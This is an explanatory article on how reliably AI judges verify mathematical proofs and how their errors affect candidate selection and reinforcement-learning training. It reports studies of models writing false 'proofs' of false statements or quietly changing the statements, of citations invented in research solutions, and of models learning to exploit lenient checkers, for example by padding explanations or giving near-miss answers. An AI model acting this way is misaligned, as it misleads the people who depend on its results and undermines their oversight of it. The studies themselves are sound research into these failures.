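Comparison can also cause false acceptances when the verifier and the generator arrive at the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier's own choice is wrong. It rejects every correct candidate, and if wrong candidates are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them. Its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 0.5, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found verifiers scoring below 0.5 on the hardest logic questions, some of which have only three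 options. They found no such effect in mathematics, where the range of possible answers is much wider.

Better solvers are better judges on average, as expected if verifiers rely on their own solutions, but the relationship depends on the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty as the average success rate of all 15 models.

| Mathematics problems | Average success rate | Verifier's balanced accuracy as its solving ability improves |
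|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Rises at first, then levels off at about 0.65 |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily, almost in a straight line |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily, then steeply once the verifier solves about 90% |

Even the best of these verifiers solved too few hard problems for comparison to work well. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one hard group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged solutions about equally well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the very easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy on those problems differed by about 0.1. Knowing the right answer didn't ensure that a verifier would find the error in someone else's argument. Kong and colleagues also found a weak link between proving and overall judging ability on doctoral-exam problems.

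### Errors that generator and verifier share

A verifier is especially likely to make the same mistake as the generator if they are the same model or closely related. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, from Sudoku to social science. They compared how models judged their own answers, answers from others in the same family (such as other sizes of Llama 3), and answers from other families.

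Their main measure assumes that a program keeps requesting new answers from the generator until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct equals the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The improvement over using the generator alone is

Verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy

Suppose a generator is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 68% of the wrong ones. About 74% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 24 points over accepting everything. If the generator is instead right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, about 83% of the accepted answers are correct, and the gain is only 3 points.

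Lu and colleagues found that verification helped least when models judged their own answers, somewhat more when they judged answers from the same model family, and most when they judged answers from other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Extra training in reasoning widened this difference. It raised Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by 35 points, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

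These comparisons mix several effects. A generator that is already 90% accurate can gain at most 10 points from any verifier. A strong model that judges other model families also checks many weaker generators, whose errors are easier to spot. Some models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model may find few remaining errors. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found signs of this self-checking in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

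The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing numerical vectors made from the text. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. This supports the idea that models share errors, but strong models also tend to resemble one another because they are often right, and their remaining errors are hard for anyone to catch.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these effects better, though it used medical questions about images instead of mathematics. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, without knowing which model wrote each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. Even so, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong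 answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of comparable answers of its own.

A model may approve its own wrong answer because it repeats the original mistake, such as misreading an image, rather than because it favours its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that ordinary judging errors on hard questions can look like self-preference. It proposes comparing how a model judges its own wrong answers with how it judges an equally capable model's wrong answers to the same questions. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiding the author's name does not correct a misunderstanding shared by the author and the judge.

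The evidence on proofs is mixed. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges gave almost no extra marks to proofs by models of their own family, after adjusting for the experts' marks and each judge's general strictness. The marking guides probably left less room for a shared misunderstanding to affect the mark. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing research-level proofs, reports that without such guides, a model checking its own proof often missed subtle flaws, even in a separate session with no memory of writing it. The developers changed the design for that reason, but the paper reports this from experience and gives no measured rate.

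Using a different company's model reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that nine leading judges together were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

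### Claims taken as given

Models also tend to go along with what the user tells them, which is known as sycophancy. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured this by asking models to prove 501 false theorems. GPT-5-mini turned competition problems from 2025 into plausible false statements, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised or discarded the results. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none.

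GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 28.5% of the false statements, Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. Most models did this more often when they could not solve the original problem. On the proof-style questions, GPT-5 did it 21% of the time when it had solved the original problem and 47% of the time when it had not.

The wording of the request had a large effect. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it, its rate fell by 34 points. They also found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to prove more than half of the same false statements when asked for a proof, but tried to disprove them 97.7% of the time when asked to do that instead. They conclude that the instruction determined what the model argued for. The model may have followed the instruction both times without detecting which statements were false.

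These findings are about provers. A judge is instead asked whether the work is correct, but its input also presents the claim as something to be proved and the text below it as a proof, so a similar effect would be unsurprising. Petrov and colleagues tested judging directly by having Qwen3-4B write four responses to each false statement and then pick the best in a knockout tournament. This lowered the share of false "proofs" only from 55.5% to about 50%. Picking a response that pointed out the problem whenever one was available would have lowered it to roughly 43%, so the model often picked a false "proof" over such a response.

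Judges can accept individual steps in the same way. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical deduction, a solution concludes that a system is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers, but never cites the rule that connects these facts. A program that checks the logic rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. The rule was among the premises, so the flaw was fairly harmless. In a research proof, the missing step may be false or may be the hardest part of the problem.

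Pandit and colleagues found more serious examples in olympiad solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at one point. Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. The verifier, an open model called Seed-OSS-36B, accepted both steps.

Newer models do better when asked to prove false statements, but unevenly. In August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues collected 168 responses by GPT-6 Astra to refuted claims, and none of them claimed a proof. The model said that the statement was false in 77 responses and admitted that it could not prove it in the other 91. That is honest, but a judge needs to recognize that a statement is false, and the model did so in fewer than half of its responses.

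Google's Gemini 4 Argon did much worse. The benchmark gives 3 points for recognising that a statement is false, 2 for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, 1 for quietly changing it, and 0 for claiming to have proved it. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 54% in August and 40% in October. To score 40%, it must have claimed a proof or quietly changed the statement in at least two in five responses.

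### Whether checking is easier than solving

All of this seems to conflict with the common intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, makes this intuition precise. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in P if a computer can also find a solution that quickly. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP because checking a filled grid only requires going through its rows, columns and boxes, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method for solving it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it.

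*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. A proof is a chain of deductions from assumptions to conclusion. The generator has to find a chain among a huge number of possibilities, while the verifier only has to check that each step of the given chain is valid.

Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions about facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Checking can also help models solve problems. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) found that models were more accurate when asked to check an arbitrary answer, such as "1", before solving the problem, probably because testing a wrong answer draws their attention to conditions they would otherwise overlook.

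But the argument from complexity assumes that every link is written out and that a simple rule can decide whether it is valid. Ordinary proofs skip steps. When a proof uses "clearly" in place of an argument, the verifier has to find the missing argument or show that there isn't one, which is itself a problem to solve. Such leaps were the most common flaw that GPT-5.5-xhigh missed in Kong and colleagues' test. The argument also assumes that the verifier carries out every check, but a language model asked for a verdict may not. The verifier in the primes example did not, although the problem was within its ability.

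Pandit and colleagues compared how well models check solutions with how well they write them. Experts spent over 500 hours marking 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. They judged 58% of the 1,860 steps correct, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged more steps accurately than it had written correctly.

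This is encouraging, but it is a low bar. If s is the share of correct steps in a solution, the share that a verifier judges correctly is

s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR

A verifier that accepts every step scores the same as the generator. It scores higher if it rejects more flawed steps than correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4's published scores on the whole test imply that it accepted about 97% of correct steps and rejected about 44% of flawed ones. At those rates, it would judge about 71% of the steps correctly in a solution where half were correct. Comparing that with the generator's 50% would make checking look much easier than solving, even though the verifier accepted more than half of the flawed steps.

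Finding the first error in an argument was harder still. GPT-5, the best of the 29 verifiers tested, had a Balanced F1 of 86% on individual steps but only 70% on finding the first error. Weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. Judging by its scores, Llama-3.3-70B rejected only about 10% of flawed steps.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a similar gap between average performance and reliability in a simpler setting. Eight open models were trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, so checking was easier than answering. After further training on a changed version of each fact, the models gave only the new answer when asked, but often still accepted the old one as well when shown it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models also recognised some real facts, such as old basketball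 scores, that they could not recall.

Whether a verifier notices a flaw also depends on how much effort it makes and what it looks for. In Pandit and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120b's Balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 61% at its lowest reasoning setting to 75% at its highest. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors more often than leading ones, by 13 points on average, and that they sometimes repeated the flawed reasoning word for word and approved it. A search for general prompts that target such failures produced 12 that, between them, led gpt-oss-120b to detect all but 3 of 140 errors. The model could therefore notice nearly all of the errors when directed to the right place. But someone checking a new proof doesn't know which prompt will reveal the flaw, and running all 12 gives the verifier 12 chances to reject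 a correct proof.

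## What false acceptances do to selection and training

Using a verifier to pick one of many candidates, or training a generator on its verdicts, favours whatever the verifier accepts. An error that is tolerable in a single verdict can therefore determine the result.

### Picking one candidate from many

Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it also gives the verifier more chances to accept a flawed one. Suppose all N candidates are flawed. The verifier rejects each with probability TNR. If its verdicts are independent, it rejects all N with probability (TNR)^N, so the probability that it accepts at least one is

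1 − (TNR)^N

With a TNR of 0.9 and 24 flawed candidates, the verifier accepts at least one about 92% of the time and accepts 2.4 on average. To lower that 92% to 5%, it would need a TNR of about 0.998.

Verdicts on the same problem are rarely independent, because candidates often share a mistake and a verifier that misses it once tends to miss it again. If the average TNR stays the same, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one false acceptance. Suppose the TNR is 0.98 on half the problems and 0.82 on the other half, so the average is still 0.9. The chance of accepting at least one of 24 flawed candidates then falls to 69%. If the verifier instead accepts every flawed candidate on one problem in ten and none on the others, the chance is 10%.

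The average number of false acceptances is 2.4 in all three cases. Correlation concentrates them on fewer problems, where more candidates or further verdicts help little. Changing the judge may not help much either. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of competition problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

### Forty-eight wrong proofs

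*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* tested GPT-5 as a grader for comparing methods of picking the best proof from many. The test used 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all written by gpt-oss-120b. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

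GPT-5 judged 41 of the 48 proofs correctly, or 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), but every proof it accepted was flawed. If each verdict were independent and had an 85.4% chance of being correct, the chance of accepting at least one of 24 flawed proofs would be 98%. A system that kept generating proofs until GPT-5 accepted one would probably have reported both problems as solved.

Two problems are too few to estimate GPT-5's general TNR. The result is still surprising because gpt-oss-120b is a much weaker model, so its errors should be easier to catch. One possible reason is that the selection methods under test chose these proofs and may already have filtered out the less convincing ones.

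Selection can work well when the pool contains a correct proof. On an easier problem from the same olympiad, gpt-oss-120b wrote 256 proofs, compared them in a knockout tournament until 16 remained, and judged each finalist 32 times. The proof with the best average score was correct in half of the runs, while a simpler selection method never found a correct one. But a method that only ranks candidates always returns one, even if all of them are wrong.

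Repeated revision can fail in a similar way. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites a study in which a system kept revising its proof and converged on a wrong one that both its solver and its grader rated essentially correct.

### Why more attempts stop helping

Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a correct candidate when a program generates N candidates and picks at random from those the verifier accepts. With p again for the base rate, the verifier accepts any one candidate with probability

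s = p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)

and the chance of submitting a correct candidate is

(p × TPR / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. More attempts raise only the second factor, so the product cannot exceed the first. The table shows the result when 5% of candidates are correct and the TPR and TNR are both 0.9.

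| Attempts | At least one correct candidate | Submits a correct one | Submits a flawed one | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 34% | 23% | 48% | 30% |
| 24 | 71% | 31% | 66% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 68% | 0% |

Real problems also differ in difficulty. A problem that is still unsolved after many attempts is probably hard, so the next answer to be accepted is more likely to be wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then checked the accepted programs with more thorough tests. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

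Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Iyengar found that the tests missed a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models, passing 31% of GPT-4o's and 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's. Both results can hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. A verifier's true negative rate (TNR) depends on the generator, so it needs measuring again whenever the generator changes.

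### Using verdicts as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. For proofs, the reward can be an AI judge's verdict. *QED-Nano* (2026), for example, describes a small proof-writing model whose developers used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, partly because it was fast.

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

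1. The generator writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
3. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, (r − m) / σ, where m is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the generator to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

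If the verifier accepts one attempt out of four, that attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. If the accepted attempt is flawed, training reinforces the flaw and discourages the others, even if one of them was correct. If the verifier accepts or rejects all four, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal.

### Random errors

A verifier's errors are random if they depend only on whether an attempt is correct, and not on anything else about it. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of TPR, and a flawed one earns 1 − TNR. The difference between them is Youden's index:

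J = TPR + TNR − 1

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO. If q is the share of attempts that are flawed and η sets the size of the training steps, q changes at the rate

dq/dt = −η (J / σ) q² (1 − q)²

When J is positive, flawed attempts gradually disappear, and a smaller positive J only slows this down. When J is zero, nothing improves, and when J is negative, flawed attempts take over. Experiments on Python programming showed the predicted reversal at J = 0.

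By this theory, even a lenient judge would be good enough. The rates in VerifierBench give a J of 0.52 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.8. But the theory assumes that training can continue for as long as necessary. According to *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, models in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 14.6 to 16.0 at J = 0.3 and 20.8 with error-free verdicts. More importantly, an AI judge's errors are not random, and it may consistently miss the same kind of flaw.

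### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic checker errors. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a perfect checker to which they deliberately added errors. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
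|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |

Accepting half of the wrong answers at random did limited damage, because no particular kind of wrong answer earned more reward than another. Accepting near misses did much more damage, because the models could learn to produce them. Within about 50 training steps, nearly all their wrong answers were close enough to pass. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

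The checker's error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict how well the models performed afterward. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses only above the true value, or only below it, it made fewer errors at first but the models ended up worse. In another run, the checker rewarded a feature that happened to accompany a bad method of solving the problem, and Qwen's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

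Systematic false rejection was less harmful than systematic false acceptance. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. With random errors, it is less clear which kind is worse. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, training went better with false rejections than with false acceptances at the same J, while OLMo did worse with false rejections.

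Adding decimals is very different from writing proofs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task somewhat closer to proof writing, in which a model was rewarded for the reasons it gave. The 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could calculate exactly which facts mattered. One deliberately lenient verifier checked whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but not whether they were all relevant.

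The model learned to pad its explanations. The average number of facts it cited rose over two runs, from between five and six to 7.5 in one and 8.6 in the other. Its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 and 0.64, whereas training with the exact program raised it to 0.84 and 0.91. Across all verifiers, lenient ones did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of misranking. Lenient verifiers were also more harmful in a second set of experiments, but the results were too imprecise to confirm the size of the difference. One AI judge that ranked explanations almost correctly did no measurable harm, though only one run used it.

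False acceptances may do more harm in training when the same error is accepted across many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. Training tended to suppress a wrong answer that the checker accepted on only a few problems, because training penalised it on the others, but could amplify one that the checker accepted on every problem. Two repairs to the checker removed the same number of errors, yet the model's final accuracy differed between them by 8 points at one training speed and 38 at another. Li and colleagues have not tested large models, but if the result holds there, the first errors to fix are those that the generator makes and the verifier accepts across many problems.

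### Which verifiers err in which direction

*Checking the Checkers* collects error rates for several types of verifier, including these three for mathematics. J follows from the other two figures.

| Verifier | False acceptances | False rejections | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares the final answer with a known one | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
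| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The AceMath figures come from a different test, with artificially corrupted solutions, so the comparison is rough. Still, the last two verifiers have similar values of J, although the language model leans toward accepting solutions and the other leans toward rejecting them. The theory of random errors would predict similar results from both, but a generator has many more false acceptances to exploit with the language model.

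Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Tests for computer programs usually err by accepting incorrect programs, because the tests leave cases out, although tests written by AI models can be too strict. In one study, 61.9% of AI-written repair tests were defective and rejected a known correct solution.

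Features unrelated to correctness can also sway some AI judges. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained against a small judge peaked early in accuracy on test problems, but its scores from the judge kept rising. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which training against judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved the model, while training against those with 81% or less left it worse than before.

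### Proposed corrections

If a verifier's error rates are known, the training program can replace each reward r with

(r − (1 − TNR)) / J

This corrected value averages 1 for correct attempts and 0 for flawed ones, but dividing by J magnifies the remaining noise more as J shrinks. With real verifiers, corrections of this kind have raised accuracy by about 1 to 7 points. One version failed when the verifier's wrong verdicts followed the pattern of the generator's own mistakes, as they can be expected to when the two share a misunderstanding.

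Other methods change the verifier. Having a small model recheck each response that an answer-comparing program rejects added 2.6 to 2.8 points, but this mainly addresses false rejections. Retraining a judge on inputs that had fooled it cut the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42, though a new search still found inputs that fooled it.

The evidence for all these methods is narrow. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one experiment, even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 21 points, possibly because its training data included the problems. Gains on older tests can therefore be misleading.

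Occasional exact checks are another option. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker on every tenth training step largely prevented the stall caused by near misses, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. For new proofs, only experts or software that checks formal proofs could provide checks that reliable.

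## Checking a proof step by step

An AI judge that reads a whole proof and returns one verdict can overlook a crucial step. In step-level verification, the verifier splits the proof into steps. For each step, it records the claim, the premises taken from earlier in the proof, and any outside results cited, then checks whether the claim follows from them.

The usual proof that √2 is irrational, for example, assumes that √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and derives 2b² = a². A later step claims that a is even because a² is even. Its premises are that a is a whole number and that a² is even, and it also relies on an outside result, that a whole number with an even square is even. The verifier can check whether the proof has established both premises, whether the outside result is true and applies here, and whether the claim follows from them.

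Two methods from 2026 apply this idea to research mathematics. The hardest test cases for both come from First Proof, which gives AI systems unpublished research problems.

### What First Proof's referees found hard

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research for the first round of *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could attempt the questions, and nobody formally graded the results. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the organisers soon found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check. Abouzaid told Scientific American that the models made mistakes no human who understood the terms would make.

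The second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was a formal test. In June 2026, 30 specialists spent two days refereeing 39 solutions by four AI systems, without knowing which system had written which. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to repair it without anyone checking the repair. Some solutions were still borderline, so *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

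The referees noticed that solutions often explained routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest steps, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". At least 12 of the 39 solutions contained a citation that was wrong, irrelevant or invented. For a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem. For a problem about random differential equations, the same system used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

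Another solution presented a key step as a known fact and cited two papers for it. One paper proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the claim and concluded that it was probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work.

Correct solutions could also be hard to check. The referees judged one solution essentially flawless, but a referee found it difficult to follow line by line because it ran its technical arguments together with very little explanation.

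### Working through the open steps

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, by the independent researcher Yifeng Sun, describes an AI agent that keeps a written file on every step of a proof. Each step is open, verified or flawed. The agent works as follows:

1. It splits the proof into the smallest steps it can and copies every sentence with mathematical content, word for word, into at least one file. Every step starts as open.
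2. It picks the most critical open step and elaborates it, which means writing a more detailed argument that reaches the same claim by the same route. If the step turns out to contain several substantial inferences, the agent splits it again.
3. It sorts what the elaboration uses into premises from the proof, outside results, and routine background such as the rules of arithmetic.
4. It audits the outside results. For each one, the file must give the exact statement used, a proof or a precise source, and a note on why the result applies. A list called the theorem ledger tracks which results still lack support.
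5. It marks the step verified if the elaboration is complete and every outside result has support. It marks the step flawed only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions do not hold. Otherwise the step stays open.
6. Before rejecting a proof, it investigates the supposed flaw again under a separate prompt. If the objection concerns only wording or an unstated convention, the step goes back to open.

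The agent accepts the proof when every step is verified and rejects it when it has confirmed a flaw. It also rejects the proof if it goes five rounds in a row without verifying or splitting an open step.

In Sun's notation, a step with claim a is valid if

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a

where Γ is the set of premises from the proof, Σ the set of outside results and T the routine background. The symbol ⊢ means that the claim follows by rigorous but informal reasoning. In the √2 example, Γ contains the two statements about a, and Σ contains the fact about even squares.

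Filling in the details of a step also tests it, because an agent that cannot do so may have found a gap. But a capable model might fill the gap with its own argument and then approve the repaired proof, much as the AI judges in *LogicGraph* apparently supplied a missing rule. Sun's instructions therefore forbid the agent from verifying a step by substituting a different argument.

The rules are stricter about accepting steps than about calling them flawed. An unsupported step blocks acceptance even if the agent cannot show that anything is wrong with it. But only objections are rechecked. Sun acknowledges that the agent never rechecks steps it has already verified for flaws, so a mistaken approval is likely to stand.

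### The test on 21 research proofs

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof's first-round problems. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. Nine of the valid proofs came from an AI research agent called Aletheia and two from OpenAI. Aletheia and OpenAI also produced one invalid proof each, and the other eight came from models whose mistakes the First Proof organisers had described. A verifier got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a step that was actually faulty.

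The table gives averages over three trials. All four verifiers used GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, and the last three ran it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
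| Codex, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The step-level agent accepted no flawed proofs, while the three simpler verifiers repeatedly accepted Aletheia's flawed proof. That proof uses the Euler characteristic, a number calculated from the shape of a space. When one space covers another k times over, its Euler characteristic is k times as large, provided the spaces consist of finitely many pieces. The proof applied this rule to spaces with infinitely many pieces, where it can fail, to reach a contradiction. The step-level agent had to list the rule as an outside result and find support for it, which exposed the error.

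The agent rejected three valid proofs, each because of an unstated convention. Two of the proofs invert the diagonal entries of a matrix, which is impossible if an entry is zero. The problem's definition allows zeros there, but specialists assume there are none. The third proof assumes that a certain group consists of matrices, as is usual in that field. The agent accepted this proof after receiving a reference solution. A referee might have asked for an extra sentence in each case, but would have been very unlikely to reject the proof.

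These results are limited evidence for the full method. Reading one sentence at a time, without the ledger or the rules about support, also gave 18 correct verdicts. In this test, the full method made one fewer false acceptance but one more false rejection. The test also included only ten invalid proofs, and a verifier with a true negative rate (TNR) of only 0.74 would reject all ten about 5% of the time.

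Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included online material about these problems. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4's training could have included it too. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but this would not detect material the model had memorised.

### Rewriting a proof as self-contained blocks

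*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, by Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, describes a method that rewrites a proof before judging it. Formal proofs are easy for software to check because every statement is precise and every lemma stands on its own, but translating research mathematics into a formal language can take months or years. Pseudo-formalization gives a proof the structure of a formal one but keeps it in ordinary language.

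The rewritten proof consists of blocks (P, c, π), where P is the block's premises, c its conclusion and π its proof. One diagram shows which blocks use the conclusions of others, and it must contain no loops, since these would be circular arguments. A second diagram shows which blocks inherit assumptions from a larger block, such as a definition that applies to a whole section of the proof.

The basic procedure has four stages:

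1. A language model rewrites the proof as blocks, under instructions not to add, omit or repair anything.
2. The model compares each block with the original and asks for a new version if the meaning has changed. In the olympiad tests, the process went ahead after three attempts even if problems remained.
3. A separate call to the model checks each block. It sees the block, the assumptions that the block inherits, and the conclusions of any other blocks it uses. It takes those conclusions as true but must check that the conditions for using them hold.
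4. A final call, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof. It discards those that result from the rewriting or are too minor for the chosen standard, and then gives the verdict.

The whole procedure can run several times, and the proof then passes only if every run accepts it.

One published example is a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early result shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma incorrectly uses this result to conclude that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two passages are some distance apart in the solution, but the call that checked the lemma received both statements together and identified the error.

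Barkallah and colleagues also prove a bound on how much text each check requires. If no block's premise list, conclusion or proof is longer than L, and blocks inherit assumptions through at most D levels, the text needed for one check is at most a constant times L(L + D + 1), however many blocks the whole proof has. The number of checks still grows with the proof. Language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, so short checks should be more accurate, but the bound limits only their length and does not guarantee accuracy.

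### How many errors the block checks find

Barkallah and colleagues score a verifier on the errors it identifies instead of on its verdicts. They measure recall, the share of known errors that the verifier finds, and precision, the share of its objections that match a known error.

One test compared pseudo-formalization with a plain AI judge on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a theorem or lemma. In one correction, the authors wrote that a lemma's proof was wrong and that they no longer knew whether their main result was true. The study's main text gives 100 papers with 109 known errors, but an appendix gives only 35 papers after filtering. Both methods used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Even after eight runs, both missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched none of them. Pseudo-formalization missed fewer known errors and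 raised fewer unmatched objections than the plain judge at every number of runs.

Some of the unmatched objections may be real errors that the authors never mentioned, so precision could be higher than measured. Recall may be overstated, though, because a verifier got credit for naming the right theorem, or a passage inside its proof, even if its reason was wrong.

The test on 16 proofs from First Proof's second round was stricter. Referees had explained what was wrong as well as where, and the verifier's objection had to match one of the 24 errors they had found. With GPT-5.5, a single run of pseudo-formalization had a recall of 66% (about 16 errors) and a precision of 77%, compared with 54% (about 13 errors) and 76% for the plain judge. Further runs raised pseudo-formalization's recall to 71% but hardly changed the plain judge's.

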